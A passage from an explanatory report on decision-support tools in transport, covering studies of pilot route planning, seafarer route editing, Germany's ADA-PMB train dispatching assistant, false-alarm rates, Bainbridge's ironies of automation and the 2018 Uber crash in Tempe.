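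The suggestion had a different effect on the San Antonio flight. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction, so most did not simply accept the suggestion. Several worked out a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then chose the eastern route without examining it as critically, and showed no sign of considering that the storms on either side might move.

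Smith and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for this outcome. It looks like automation bias, but a general instruction to consider alternatives would not have prevented it, because these pilots had already considered one. They needed to ask what could go wrong with the suggested route. One pilot who chose the eastern route with the automatic version said afterwards that the western one was better, so at least some of these choices did not reflect a firm preference.

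In the on-request version, the tool's answer depended on what the pilot asked for. A pilot who asked for no turbulence or rain got the dangerous eastern route, while one who allowed a little of both got the western route. One pilot who was given the eastern route then examined the weather, sketched a western route and chose it. But only three pilots in this group explored more than one direction, fewer than in either of the other groups.

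Sketching did not guarantee a good plan either. The one pilot in that group who chose the eastern route did so by picking each waypoint to avoid the nearest storm, without ever comparing the eastern and western routes as a whole. He said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot went around the entire storm system to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

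### What the suggestions were worth

The flight from Oakland to Joliet shows what people can lose without a recommendation. The detours north and south of the storms were almost equally long, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one a headwind. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten had not looked at the wind map. Every pilot with the automatic version went north, as the tool suggested. This was partly luck, because the tool searched for the shortest route, not the best wind.

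These counts allow a rough estimate of when an automatic suggestion is worth having. On the Oakland flight, the share of pilots who chose the better route was 60% with sketching and 100% with the automatic version. On the San Antonio flight, the share who avoided the poor route was 90% with sketching and 60% with the automatic version. If a fraction *q* of all suggestions are poor, the automatic version does less harm overall as long as

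0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.3*qH*,

where *H* is the harm from taking a poor route like the one to San Antonio, divided by the harm from taking an inefficient one like the southern route to Joliet. If 1% of suggestions are poor, *H* must be below 132. If 10% are poor, it must be below 12.

A crew that took the eastern route could still turn away if it saw the storms growing, so the average harm might be modest. But flying into a severe thunderstorm could easily be more than 132 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late. With only ten pilots per group and one flight of each kind, these thresholds are very uncertain. Still, they show that to settle the question, a designer needs to know how often the tool's advice is poor and how bad the results could be, as well as how the tool usually performs.

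On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots could go north of an isolated storm, which was quicker, or south, which used about 2% more fuel but stayed further from where the storm might grow. Pilots in every group split between the two, and nobody could say objectively which choice was right. Smith and colleagues take this as a reason to let people build their own plans even when a tool offers suggestions.

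### Helping pilots before an emergency

The three versions of the flight-planning tool differed mainly in how much of the planning the software did. Zhang and colleagues instead compared two kinds of help. They asked 32 professional pilots to choose a diversion airport in a series of realistic scenarios, which four other pilots had helped check and refine.

All versions of the tool had a map of nearby airports and a table with each airport's runways, weather, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival. The recommendation version ranked the airports only in an emergency, and marked up to three as the best options. Pilots could see and change the ranking criteria. The continuous version pointed out possible limitations at each airport throughout the flight and adjusted these hints in an emergency, but did not rank the airports. Another version gave hints throughout the flight and added recommendations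 in an emergency. A baseline version had no AI.

This design fits how pilots already work. During a normal flight, they keep track of where they could land if something went wrong. Many airlines also train them to go through the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits before making a decision. Hints given early help pilots collect the facts while they still have time, whereas a recommendation that first appears in an emergency helps only at the end of that sequence.

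Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance but slow decisions, and hoped that adding recommendations would make up the lost time. Pilots with continuous support accepted the tool better and thought more about matters beyond its limits. They decided faster when they also had recommendations. So encouraging people to think for themselves does not always slow their decisions in an emergency, if they can do some of the thinking beforehand. But Zhang and colleagues also found that this forward reasoning can be disrupted.

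Better reasoning does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues predicted that over-reliance would fall, but their summary of the main findings does not list a reduction. The study is therefore better evidence about how pilots think, how fast they decide and what they like than about how often they avoid bad airports.

The approach also depends on quiet periods. A long flight usually has them, but a train dispatcher on a busy evening may go from one conflict to the next. Constant hints about conflicts that might never happen could then interfere with the dispatcher's work.

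Another option is to hide the recommendation until the person has made an initial choice. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, but people disliked it. It also leaves them without help during that first choice, which is when the sketching pilots overlooked the wind.

### Route suggestions that seafarers can edit

A tool can also make a suggestion and let the person change it. Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues tested this in *Autonomy aweigh* (2025) with experienced seafarers, 20 in a ship simulator and 48 online. Each seafarer planned three voyages of two to five days, trying to use as little fuel as possible. They used an ordinary digital chart for one voyage, a tool that suggested routes for another, and the same tool with an editing function for the third. The editing function updated the fuel use and travel time when they moved a waypoint.

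The table shows average ratings. The simulator figures cover 18 people because a technical fault spoiled two surveys.

| | Chart | Suggestions | Editable suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100), simulator | 41.7 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| Usability (0–100), online | 44.4 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| Trust (1–7), simulator | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trust (1–7), online | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Autonomy (1–6), simulator | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
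| Autonomy (1–6), online | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Suggestions made the task easier than the chart did, but did not significantly increase trust or the feeling of control. Adding the editing function increased both, though the gains were small online.

Interviews in the simulator suggest why editing mattered. One suggested route went through the Strait of Messina but didn't account for the maritime pilot, a local expert the ship would have to take on board there. A seafarer who knew this could change the route and see the consequences. Others described the suggestions as a kind of brainstorming that showed them routes they had never considered. But 12 of the 20 participants raised the problem of intrusive suggestions, including routes they would not sail, which they thought could be dangerous for less experienced colleagues.

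Zoubir and colleagues also asked all the seafarers which parts of route planning they wanted to automate. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 is neutral and higher numbers mean more automation, the averages were 3.9 for gathering information and 4.0 for analysing it, but only 2.8 for choosing an action and 3.0 for carrying it out. The seafarers clearly preferred help with making decisions to having them automated. The results are ratings and interviews, with no comparison of the fuel used on each route, so they do not show whether this help improves decisions. Seafarers could have felt more in control even if their edits made good routes worse.

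But preferences matter for other reasons. Rieth (2023) describes a system that works out the order in which aircraft should approach an airport. Controllers who use it have to check the order and then carry it out more or less passively, although they had seen creating that order as the attraction of their job. The system displaces their judgement, and checking uses up some of the time it was meant to save.

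### An assistant that interrupts

Unrequested advice can also come at a bad moment. Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators*, tested an assistant with four Swedish vessel traffic operators, who had between six and 18 years of experience. A researcher triggered the messages remotely, so the study tested the concept, not working software. Some messages only gave information, such as the estimated position of a ship whose tracking signal had disappeared. Others suggested an action or said that the assistant would contact the ship.

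The operators found the messages short and relevant, and thought suggestions could be valuable in a very stressful situation. They let the assistant do some tasks, but disagreed with some of its suggestions and could not always tell what information the suggestions were based on. One operator was dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor when the assistant sent a reminder that nobody had looked at a different area for 20 minutes. The reminder might have been useful if it had come five minutes later.

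All four operators preferred to contact ships by radio when a situation was urgent. If the assistant sends a text warning and someone on the ship presses "acknowledge", the operator cannot be sure that the right person has understood it. A voice on the radio is better evidence. The operators also had no way to start an exchange with the assistant, and one complained that it was delegating tasks to them. They wanted to ask it for information, give it work and edit its messages before it sent them.

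The simulator study had four participants, two of whom were watching an unfamiliar area, so it cannot show how often such an assistant would help or distract. But the dragging anchor case shows that immediate recommendations need to account for the operator's workload as well as the traffic.

### When each design works best

Someone with only a few seconds to act has no time to work out a plan. Airliners therefore carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close, and airlines train pilots to obey it immediately. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the system told one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo aircraft that was descending as its own system had instructed, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

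This is a strong argument for giving people a direct answer. The collision avoidance system has a narrow task, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. A pilot is unlikely to know anything in those few seconds that would justify ignoring the system's instruction. An immediate recommendation works best when time is short and the tool has the information that matters. It can also work well when there is more time, if its errors are mild or easy to see. The weakness in the San Antonio suggestion was neither mild nor easy to see. It lay in how the tool treated the forecast, and nothing on the screen drew attention to that.

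In planning, people can safely disagree with a tool more often. While a dispatcher at Alaska Airlines is working on a route, Flyways sends alerts about possible improvements, such as a change that would save seven minutes. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, Aerospace America reported. They did not approve everything automatically, perhaps partly because they already had a route in mind to compare with each suggestion. The figure does not show whether they rejected the right ones, but turning down a seven-minute saving does little harm.

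Advice on request suits someone who knows there is a problem and what a good solution requires, but has too many options to search by hand. On the Oakland flight, nine of the ten pilots with this version chose the efficient northern route. The design fails when people do not realise they need help. Praetorius and colleagues describe how, one evening in July 2009, a vessel traffic operator near Gothenburg noticed a ship moving strangely on radar. It had no transponder data, and the operator assumed it was a fishing boat. About half an hour later, the crew of the chemical tanker *Maria M* reported that they had run aground. The operator had no reason to ask for advice, so a tool would have had to raise the alarm itself.

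Letting people build the plan works best when they have time, when they have information that the tool lacks, or when the choice involves a trade-off that experts reasonably disagree about. It works less well when there are many possible plans or when people may overlook important data, as some pilots did with the wind. A tool can make such oversights less likely by highlighting the headwind without recommending a route.

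Designers can also combine these approaches. Smith and colleagues propose showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them, and warning the pilot when any route passes too close to bad weather. Comparing two routes might prompt pilots to ask, as sketching did, which would be safer if the forecast were wrong. Smith and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that pilots might concentrate on the routes on the screen and miss a better one the tool had not found.

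## Where data-driven tools fail in live operation

The tool that sent some pilots between two thunderstorms near San Antonio gave reasonable routes on other flights in the same experiment. A brittle tool like this, which fails in situations it was not built for, is different from an inaccurate one. A train dispatcher soon learns to allow for a forecast that is two minutes out every day. A brittle forecast may be right to the minute for months and then be an hour out when a storm brings down trees on two lines.

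Advice can fail in live operation for at least five reasons:

- Facts are missing from the data. No sensor reports the sticking door on the intercity.
- Conditions are unlike the training data. A model trained on ordinary delays has seen few evenings with three faults at once.
- The picture is out of date when the advice arrives, because the trains kept moving while the software was computing.
- The effects reach beyond the area that the software models. A plan that clears one junction can block the next.
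- The advice does not fit the work. It may be right, but acting on it takes longer than the operator has.

Only the mismatch with training data is specific to learned models. When nobody has time to use the software's advice, trains run just as late, but this is not strictly brittleness because the software may have worked perfectly. It tends to happen at the same times as the other failures. DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs most of Germany's rail network, has encountered most of these problems with ADA-PMB, a train dispatching assistant it has piloted since 2020.

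### From snapshot to recommendation

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes software that starts each run by taking a snapshot of the trains' positions, the routes that signallers have already set, the track closures and the timetable. It keeps only what falls within its own area and time horizon. The horizon is often 20 minutes, because too much can change after that, but a single-track line with passing places far apart needs a longer one.

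The software then works out which routes and speeds are possible for each train. Even between two main signals, a train has many possible speed profiles, because it might run through at full speed, brake to a stop, or start from a standstill. A simplified example in the paper has ten for one short stretch.

Next, a commercial optimiser looks for the combination of routes, speeds and train orders that gives the least total delay at scheduled stops, taking account of each train's priority. Its 60-second limit is often too short to find the best plan and prove that it is the best. As it searches, the optimiser tracks the delay in the best plan so far and a lower bound that no plan can beat. If the best plan has 100 minutes of delay and the bound is 93, the plan is at most 7% away from the optimum. ADA-PMB accepts a gap of up to 10%, so it uses this plan. If the bound had reached only 85, ADA-PMB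 would discard the same plan, even though it might be the best one.

Zieger and Richta's example target for this step is that at least 90% of runs should come within 10% at peak times. The assistant delivers recommendations every minute, so if it only just met that target, about six runs an hour would produce nothing. Giving no advice is better than giving bad advice, but the gaps are likely to come when traffic is dense and dispatchers most want help.

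By the time the optimiser finishes, its data is out of date, because a train travelling at 160 km/h covers 2.7 km in a minute. ADA-PMB therefore compares the plan with the latest positions and routes, and keeps to the planned speeds and times as far as the new situation allows. It does this before recommending any action, such as letting one train overtake another or moving a train to a different track. Each recommendation names the trains and the place and shows how much time is left to act.

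This check makes up for the minute of computing but not for the time the dispatcher takes afterwards. If the dispatcher takes two more minutes to read the advice and phone the signaller, the same train will have gone another 5.3 km. The time display lets the dispatcher skip advice that will expire before the signaller picks up the phone.

### Why the company did not rely on a learned model

DB InfraGO must not favour any of the train companies that use its tracks, including Deutsche Bahn's own. If a competitor's train has to wait at a junction while a Deutsche Bahn train passes, the competitor may want to know why. With an optimiser, DB InfraGO can point to the goal, the rules and how far the plan could be from the best possible one. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned model because it is hard to explain why such a model produced a plan, or to prove that the plan is optimal. They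 also say that these models usually perform poorly when fast, slow and freight trains share a line. Germany's Federal Network Agency checks the tool for bias, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*.

Zieger and Richta also had doubts about the simpler rules of thumb that most fast methods use. These rules settle one conflict at a time, which can create new conflicts further on, and they don't measure how far the result is from the best plan.

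ADA-PMB uses a learned model, but only in a small role. If the previous run's plan is no use for a particular train, the model predicts that train's speed profile and passes it to the optimiser as a hint about where to search first. The optimiser can ignore the hint. Richta (2025) reports that this improves performance by up to about 10%. The team also tested a model that predicted whether two trains should swap places, but left it out because it brought no significant improvement.

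This is a good way to limit the harm a brittle model can do. On a day unlike any in its training data, the learned model may give poor hints, but these can only slow the search. The worst likely result is a run that misses the 10% mark and produces no advice. The hints cannot put two trains on the same track or give one company's trains priority.

The optimiser's proof of quality covers only the situation described in the data. If a closure is missing from the data, the optimiser can find a plan with a gap of 0% that sends a train onto a closed track. Such a plan is useless, even though the signaller and the signalling system should stop the train from going there.

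### What the data leave out

ADA-PMB does not account for conflicts in which two journeys need the same staff or rolling stock, partly because it lacks the data. If it recommends holding a regional train for six minutes and the driver has only five minutes between that trip and the next, the next train will leave late, and the tool will not have counted that delay. Richta told a rail conference in November 2025 that accurate data on maintenance and closures are critical, Railway Gazette International reported. Timetable planners and regional control centres can add this information to the main feed, but they have to remember to do so.

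Some data is missing because companies want to keep it private. Naldini, Oddi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organizing railway traffic management*, note that competing train companies may not want to reveal how many passengers they carry or what a delay costs them. Dispatchers then have little besides the delays themselves on which to base decisions. In the example of the late intercity, they would hold the fuller train, at more than twice the cost to passengers. Better software would help only if the companies agreed to share their figures or had another way to get their interests taken into account.

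A different weakness of learned forecasts is that they can struggle when several disruptions coincide. Deutsche Bahn makes about 150 million forecasts a day for more than 20,000 journeys. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, its head of digitalisation, said the system can allow for 20 minutes' delay from known roadworks and add ten minutes if something else happens on the way. But if a set of points fails as well, the system "reaches its limits", according to heise online's *Forecasting machine*.

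Combinations of faults are difficult for data-driven tools because each combination is rare in the records. Suppose there are 20 kinds of fault, and each affects 1% of journeys independently of the others. With 20,000 journeys a day, a year's records would contain about 73,000 examples of each fault but only about seven of any particular set of three, and there are 1,140 such sets. Real faults tend to occur together, because one storm can cause several. That adds examples, but many of them come from the same few days, so they may be a poor guide to the next storm.

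Deutsche Bahn responded by letting dispatchers enter their own forecasts after talking to the driver. This seems sensible, because a dispatcher can find out by phone that the points will be working again in ten minutes, even when the combination of faults is unusual.

Tools trained in simulators also inherit the simplifications their designers made. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, used reinforcement learning to reschedule between 7 and 80 trains in the Flatland simulator. Their method nearly doubled the number of trains that reached their destinations compared with simpler approaches, and fewer than 5% got permanently stuck. However, the simulated railway never ran short of staff or trains, messages always arrived, and every train ran at the same speed. The researchers chose equal speeds to make traffic denser, which made the task harder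 in one way, but it also meant that no express caught up with a freight train, one of the main problems dispatchers handle on mixed lines.

Nobody can list in advance every situation missing from a tool's data. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before several of them mishandled a freeway construction closure.

### Plans that clash at a boundary

The time an optimiser needs usually grows faster than the size of the problem, so ADA-PMB cannot plan for the whole German network at once. DB InfraGO divides the network into areas and runs a separate copy of the software for each. A plan that works well in one area may then cause problems in a neighbouring one.

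Suppose an express is stuck behind a freight train in area A, and both are heading for a single-track line in area B. If nothing changes, the express will reach the boundary at 10:22. The plan for area A moves the freight train into a passing loop, so the express can overtake it and reach the boundary at 10:14. The plan for area B still assumes the express will arrive at 10:22, so it sends a local train the other way along the single track from 10:12 to 10:18. The express has to wait at the boundary until 10:18, so moving the freight train aside saves the express four minutes instead of eight.

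DB InfraGO tries to put the boundaries between areas where few decisions remain, for example where a single track becomes a double one. It also plans to pass results from each area to the next. Area B would then have the express's new arrival time and could send the local train later. But each area uses only information about the trains coming into it, so Area A would not find out that the express will have to wait and could not reconsider whether to move the freight train.

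The runs in neighbouring areas also finish at different times. Zieger and Richta expect that the plans may take several runs to settle. If that takes three or four minutes, the advice could change while a dispatcher is on the phone about it.

Naldini and colleagues tested a different way to divide the problem, in which the boundaries move with the trains. Software for each train identifies the other trains it could soon conflict with, proposes plans for that group, and looks for a combination compatible with the other trains' proposals. The control centre then merges the results. In simulations of a busy line in Lombardy, the method led to less delay than an established central optimiser, mainly because of how it divided the problem. Some boundaries remain, because two trains too far apart to count as neighbours may still end up with incompatible plans, which the control centre then has to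 repair.

### Good advice that nobody has time to use

In the pilots, ADA-PMB's recommendations appear in a separate window beside the main control system. The train dispatcher reads a recommendation, looks up the trains by number in the main system, decides whether the recommendation makes sense, and phones the signaller. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers leave some recommendations unused as a result, especially under heavy stress with many conflicts, which is when the tool was supposed to help most.

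Suppose a dispatcher takes two minutes to look up each recommendation, judge it and pass it on by phone. Four conflicts in the next 20 minutes would take eight minutes to handle. Fifteen would take half an hour, so at least five recommendations would expire even if nobody else called. If a digital link cut the time per recommendation to 30 seconds, the dispatcher could handle all 15 in less than eight minutes. A better optimiser could not save this time. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (2025), published in the trade magazine Deine Bahn, lists seven lessons from AI projects in rail operations, and the first is that integrating the software into existing systems is decisive.

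DB InfraGO plans to mark the location of a predicted conflict on the main screen with a warning symbol. The dispatcher would click the symbol to see the recommendation, then accept or reject it. An accepted recommendation would go to the signaller's screen, and the two would need to talk only if the signaller disagreed. This should save a lot of time, but people also use phone calls to share information that no database contains. A signaller who rings about an overtaking may mention that the freight train is struggling on the hill. A button in the recommendation for calling the other person would make it easier to keep sharing some of this information.

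The most detailed figures on use come from Frankfurt. Richta reports that trains followed ADA-PMB's merging advice 7,183 times and did not follow it 3,048 times, so about 70% of the recommendations took effect. Trains that ran as recommended gained about 100 seconds against the timetable on average. The effect varied widely by location and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

The 100 seconds could partly reflect when dispatchers have time to follow advice. For example, a tool with no effect might give half of its recommendations on calm evenings, when trains lose one minute each and dispatchers follow 90% of the advice. It might give the other half on bad evenings, when trains lose five minutes each and dispatchers follow only 50%. Trains would then lose 2.4 minutes on average when dispatchers followed the advice and 4.3 minutes when they didn't, so the tool would appear to save almost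 two minutes per train.

Richta describes the figure as a statistical estimate, which may include a correction for this. A more convincing test would be to turn the recommendations off during randomly chosen hours and compare the delays. The advice may well help, since an optimiser can compare far more plans than a person can, but we cannot tell by how much from the Frankfurt counts alone.

### Where ADA-PMB stands in 2026

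The first pilot, on Berlin's suburban railway, had ended by September 2025. It was a relatively easy case because all the trains run at similar speeds. By November 2025, the assistant was in use around Frankfurt, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, between Munich and Lindau, and in North Rhine-Westphalia. Parts of the line to Lindau have no separate train dispatcher, so signallers receive the advice directly, decide what to do and carry it out themselves.

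In March 2026, a panel convened by the German transport ministry, Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), reported that dispatchers in Germany were still using AI only in pilots. It recommended wider use of an AI dispatching assistant from DB InfraGO, though it did not mention ADA-PMB by name. The panel said the company should test the assistant on at least ten lines during 2026, connect it to the main dispatching system by early 2027, and then introduce it in stages, starting with about 10 to 20 more sections of line. In November 2025, DB InfraGO had hoped to show the assistant's recommendations on dispatchers' main screens by December 2026. Some of the remaining work is basic, such as installing Wi-Fi in signal boxes.

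The task force also reported an improvement of "up to" 100 seconds on pilot lines, whereas Richta had given 100 seconds as an average. The difference affects any estimate of what a national rollout would achieve.

The panel also wants a component that considers train companies' suggestions, which could supply some of the facts about passengers and costs that a central tool lacks. The component would need careful supervision, because every company has a reason to describe its own trains as urgent.

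### Changing the assumptions during a disruption

ADA-PMB helps with routine dispatching. A broken overhead wire or a flooded line is harder because the facts keep changing. In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi used analyses of past disruptions and interviews with experts in Great Britain to identify seven requirements for tools that support staff in such cases. They then compared the requirements with ten principles for transport automation that Balfe and colleagues published in 2012 after studying signallers who worked with automatic route-setting software.

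| What makes disruption difficult | Balfe's principles | What the tool needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay must not spread or last | Competent, accountable | Support the main tasks and leave responsibility with the staff in charge |
| Several organisations have different priorities | Visible | Show each role the information it needs for its decisions |
| People make separate plans by phone | Observable | Give everyone the same view of the situation and the forecast |
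| Every event is different | Robust, reliable | Perform about equally well in many kinds of event |
| Forecasts depend on personal experience | Proactive control, understandable | Show the future effects of a plan in a way that less experienced staff can follow |
| New facts and priorities emerge | Directable | Let staff change the plan and the goals as they go |
| Staff ignore tools they rarely use | Protection against skill loss | Be useful on ordinary days as well |

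Golightly and Dadashi do not always follow Balfe's principles closely. Balfe's principle about skill loss is meant to protect people's ability to do the job without automation, but Golightly and Dadashi use it to argue that staff should get regular practice with the tool. A tool could easily meet one of these aims and not the other.

The need to direct the tool matters most of these for brittleness. Suppose a broken wire blocks a line at 16:00, and engineers expect to reopen it at 16:40. Twelve trains are on their way, and a diversion would add an hour to each journey. The tool recommends holding the trains until the line reopens. At 16:15 an engineer phones the dispatcher to say the repair will take until 18:00. A train that reaches the break at 16:20 would now wait 100 minutes instead of 20, so it should take the diversion.

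If the dispatcher can enter the new reopening time, the tool can replan all 12 trains at once. If the screen has only "accept" and "reject" buttons, the dispatcher can't correct the time and has to reject the advice for one train after another and work out the diversions by hand. The tool may make the same recommendations again a minute later because it still has the wrong reopening time.

A long disruption can involve repeated rounds of investigation, repair and replanning, as Golightly and Dadashi describe. In the rush hour, engineers may make a safe temporary repair to keep some trains running and finish the job overnight. That changes how many trains can get through and when the line reopens. Staff therefore need to be able to change the tool's assumptions throughout the incident.

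Golightly and Dadashi also use more general principles from Klein and colleagues, including that automation should indicate when it is not suited to the situation. ADA-PMB's 10% rule partly follows this principle, because the assistant gives no advice when it cannot show that a plan is good. But the rule only detects problems that are too hard to solve in a minute, and it gives no warning when the reopening time is wrong. Showing the main assumptions next to the advice, with the time of the last update, would let the dispatcher notice such an error.

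Staff may resist using a tool they cannot direct. Golightly and Dadashi report that some signallers were reluctant to use automatic route setting, an earlier form of automation, or even switched it off, when they could not understand what it was going to do or step in before it made a poor decision. This can cause serious trouble where a railway has planned its timetable or control desks around the automation. The seven requirements come from studies of how people manage disruption now, and nobody had built and tested a tool that met them. They are a good guide to what staff would need, but weaker evidence of how much delay such a tool would prevent.

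### When most alarms are false

Some tools only draw attention to a problem and leave the rest to the operator. These can fail by raising too many alarms, even if they are very accurate.

Suppose a road control room has 500 cameras, and software checks each of them once a minute for crashes, stopped cars and people on the carriageway. That makes 720,000 checks a day. If only 0.01% of them raise a false alarm, operators get 72 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes. If there are also ten real incidents a day and the software catches nine, operators get 81 alarms, of which about 11% are real.

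The software raises a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 checks of an empty road, but it makes so many of these checks that false alarms still outnumber real ones. On a quieter network with one incident a day, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

The software may be good enough even though only 11% of its alarms are real. If an operator needs 30 seconds to look at the picture and dismiss a false alarm, the 72 false alarms take 36 minutes a day. That is four minutes for each real incident found, which is little time to spend on spotting a stopped car on a motorway. The greater danger is that operators get into the habit of dismissing alarms without looking. An operator who dismissed them all would be right 89% of the time but would miss every incident the software had caught.

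The designer could require two alarms in a row before alerting anyone. If one in ten false alarms lasts into the next minute, about seven false alarms a day would remain. If the software still catches nine incidents, more than half of all alarms would be real. Alerts would arrive a minute later, which might be acceptable for debris on the hard shoulder but not for a person on the carriageway.

ADA-PMB has a much easier task in this respect, because its advice usually concerns a decision that the dispatcher has to make anyway. About 500 trains a day run between Frankfurt and Hanau, and somebody has to decide the order in which they merge. This is partly why trains could follow 70% of its recommendations, while operators would have to dismiss 89% of the camera alarms. The comparison is loose, because a followed recommendation is not necessarily right, but it suggests that a railway's good experience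 with a dispatching tool is weak evidence of how well its staff would work with a detector for rare events.

Research offers limited help with how operators cope. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 recent studies from power stations, railways and other control rooms. Only 11 evaluated a system with its users in mind, and only two were about railways.

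The false-alarm rate can also change with the weather. Suppose the camera software has seldom processed images of thick fog, and its false-alarm rate rises to 1% for two hours one morning. It would raise 600 false alarms, which would take one operator five hours to check at 30 seconds each. The operator would fall behind when other drivers would also find it hardest to see a stopped car. Over a month, that morning would raise the average only from 72 false alarms a day to about 92. A control room that looked only at the monthly average could easily miss the problem, so it should count false alarms separately for fog, heavy rain and darkness.

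## Whether a supervising operator can still step in

A tool that seldom fails leaves its supervisor with little to do until the day it does. *Ironies of Automation (Bainbridge, 1983)* argues that this makes people worse at the job automation leaves them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument has four steps:

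1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.
2. An operator who mostly watches pays less attention, knows less about what is going on and gets out of practice.
3. Something is usually wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the task needs more skill than ordinary work.
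4. The operator is therefore least prepared when the job is hardest.

An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge expects an expert who has only monitored for a long time to control the process like a beginner. The expert may also not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

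Automation can make a system safer even if it leaves the supervisor out of practice. Suppose a tool fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. A better version fails once in 10,000 hours, but the supervisor, now out of practice, catches only 30%. The system is still much safer, with one failure getting through about every 14,000 hours. The danger is that the company still counts on the supervisor to catch 90%, and so expects one uncaught failure in 100,000 hours when there would be about seven.

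### Attention, awareness and skill

A supervising train dispatcher might fail to resolve a conflict because they were looking at a phone. They might be watching the right screen but not know that a set of points failed ten minutes ago. Or they might understand the situation but be out of practice because they haven't rerouted a train by hand for a year. The evidence is stronger for some of these problems than for others.

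The evidence is strongest for lapses of attention. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Later research, including in air traffic control, found that people are also worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

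Situation awareness means knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge reports that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The time needed to catch up must vary a good deal, since a driver on an empty road has much less to learn than a controller handling 15 aircraft.

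The transport evidence here on loss of skill consists mostly of warnings. Procter and Rouncefield cite several studies predicting that air traffic controllers' skills will decline if they only supervise. A direct test would compare how the same controllers handle a simulated emergency before and after a year of supervising. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for, so lost skill could also make monitoring worse.

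An alarm can regain an operator's attention in a second, but it cannot replace the minutes needed to build a picture of the traffic or the weeks needed to practise a skill.

### What the supervisor has to notice

Suppose that at 10:05:00 software proposes turning an aircraft to avoid a conflict at 10:08:00. Under management by consent, the software waits for the controller's approval, so a controller who is busy until 10:07 has one minute left to approve the turn or find something better. Under management by exception with a 20-second veto period, the aircraft starts to turn at 10:05:20 unless the controller vetoes it, even if no one has looked at the proposal.

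If the software is right 99% of the time and the controller is too busy to respond to 100 of its proposals, requiring consent delays 99 good instructions and holds back one bad one, while management by exception lets the software carry out all 100. Consent is the better choice only if the bad instruction would do more harm than the 99 delays combined. That could easily be true of turns that bring aircraft close together, but it probably isn't true of small speed changes.

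The Shannon experiment cannot settle which arrangement is better at catching mistakes, because it included no wrong advice.

Letting the supervisor approve or veto the software's proposals doesn't help if the software misses the conflict, because it then proposes nothing. The supervisor has to notice the danger without a prompt and realise that the software is not dealing with it.

### The crash in Tempe

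On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was driving itself on a mapped route. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and take over in an emergency.

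| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
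| 1.2 | Recognised the emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

Every time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

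Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. A second of braking at the software's limit would have cut the car's speed by about 16 mph, but the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the real reduction would have been nearer 6 mph.

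The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. This estimate is slightly cautious because it ignores the extra time a braking car takes to reach the pedestrian. But it treats the operator as a driver, and a supervisor must also decide whether to intervene. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent. An operator who saw the pedestrian and waited one second to find out whether the car would brake would have used a quarter to a half of the available time.

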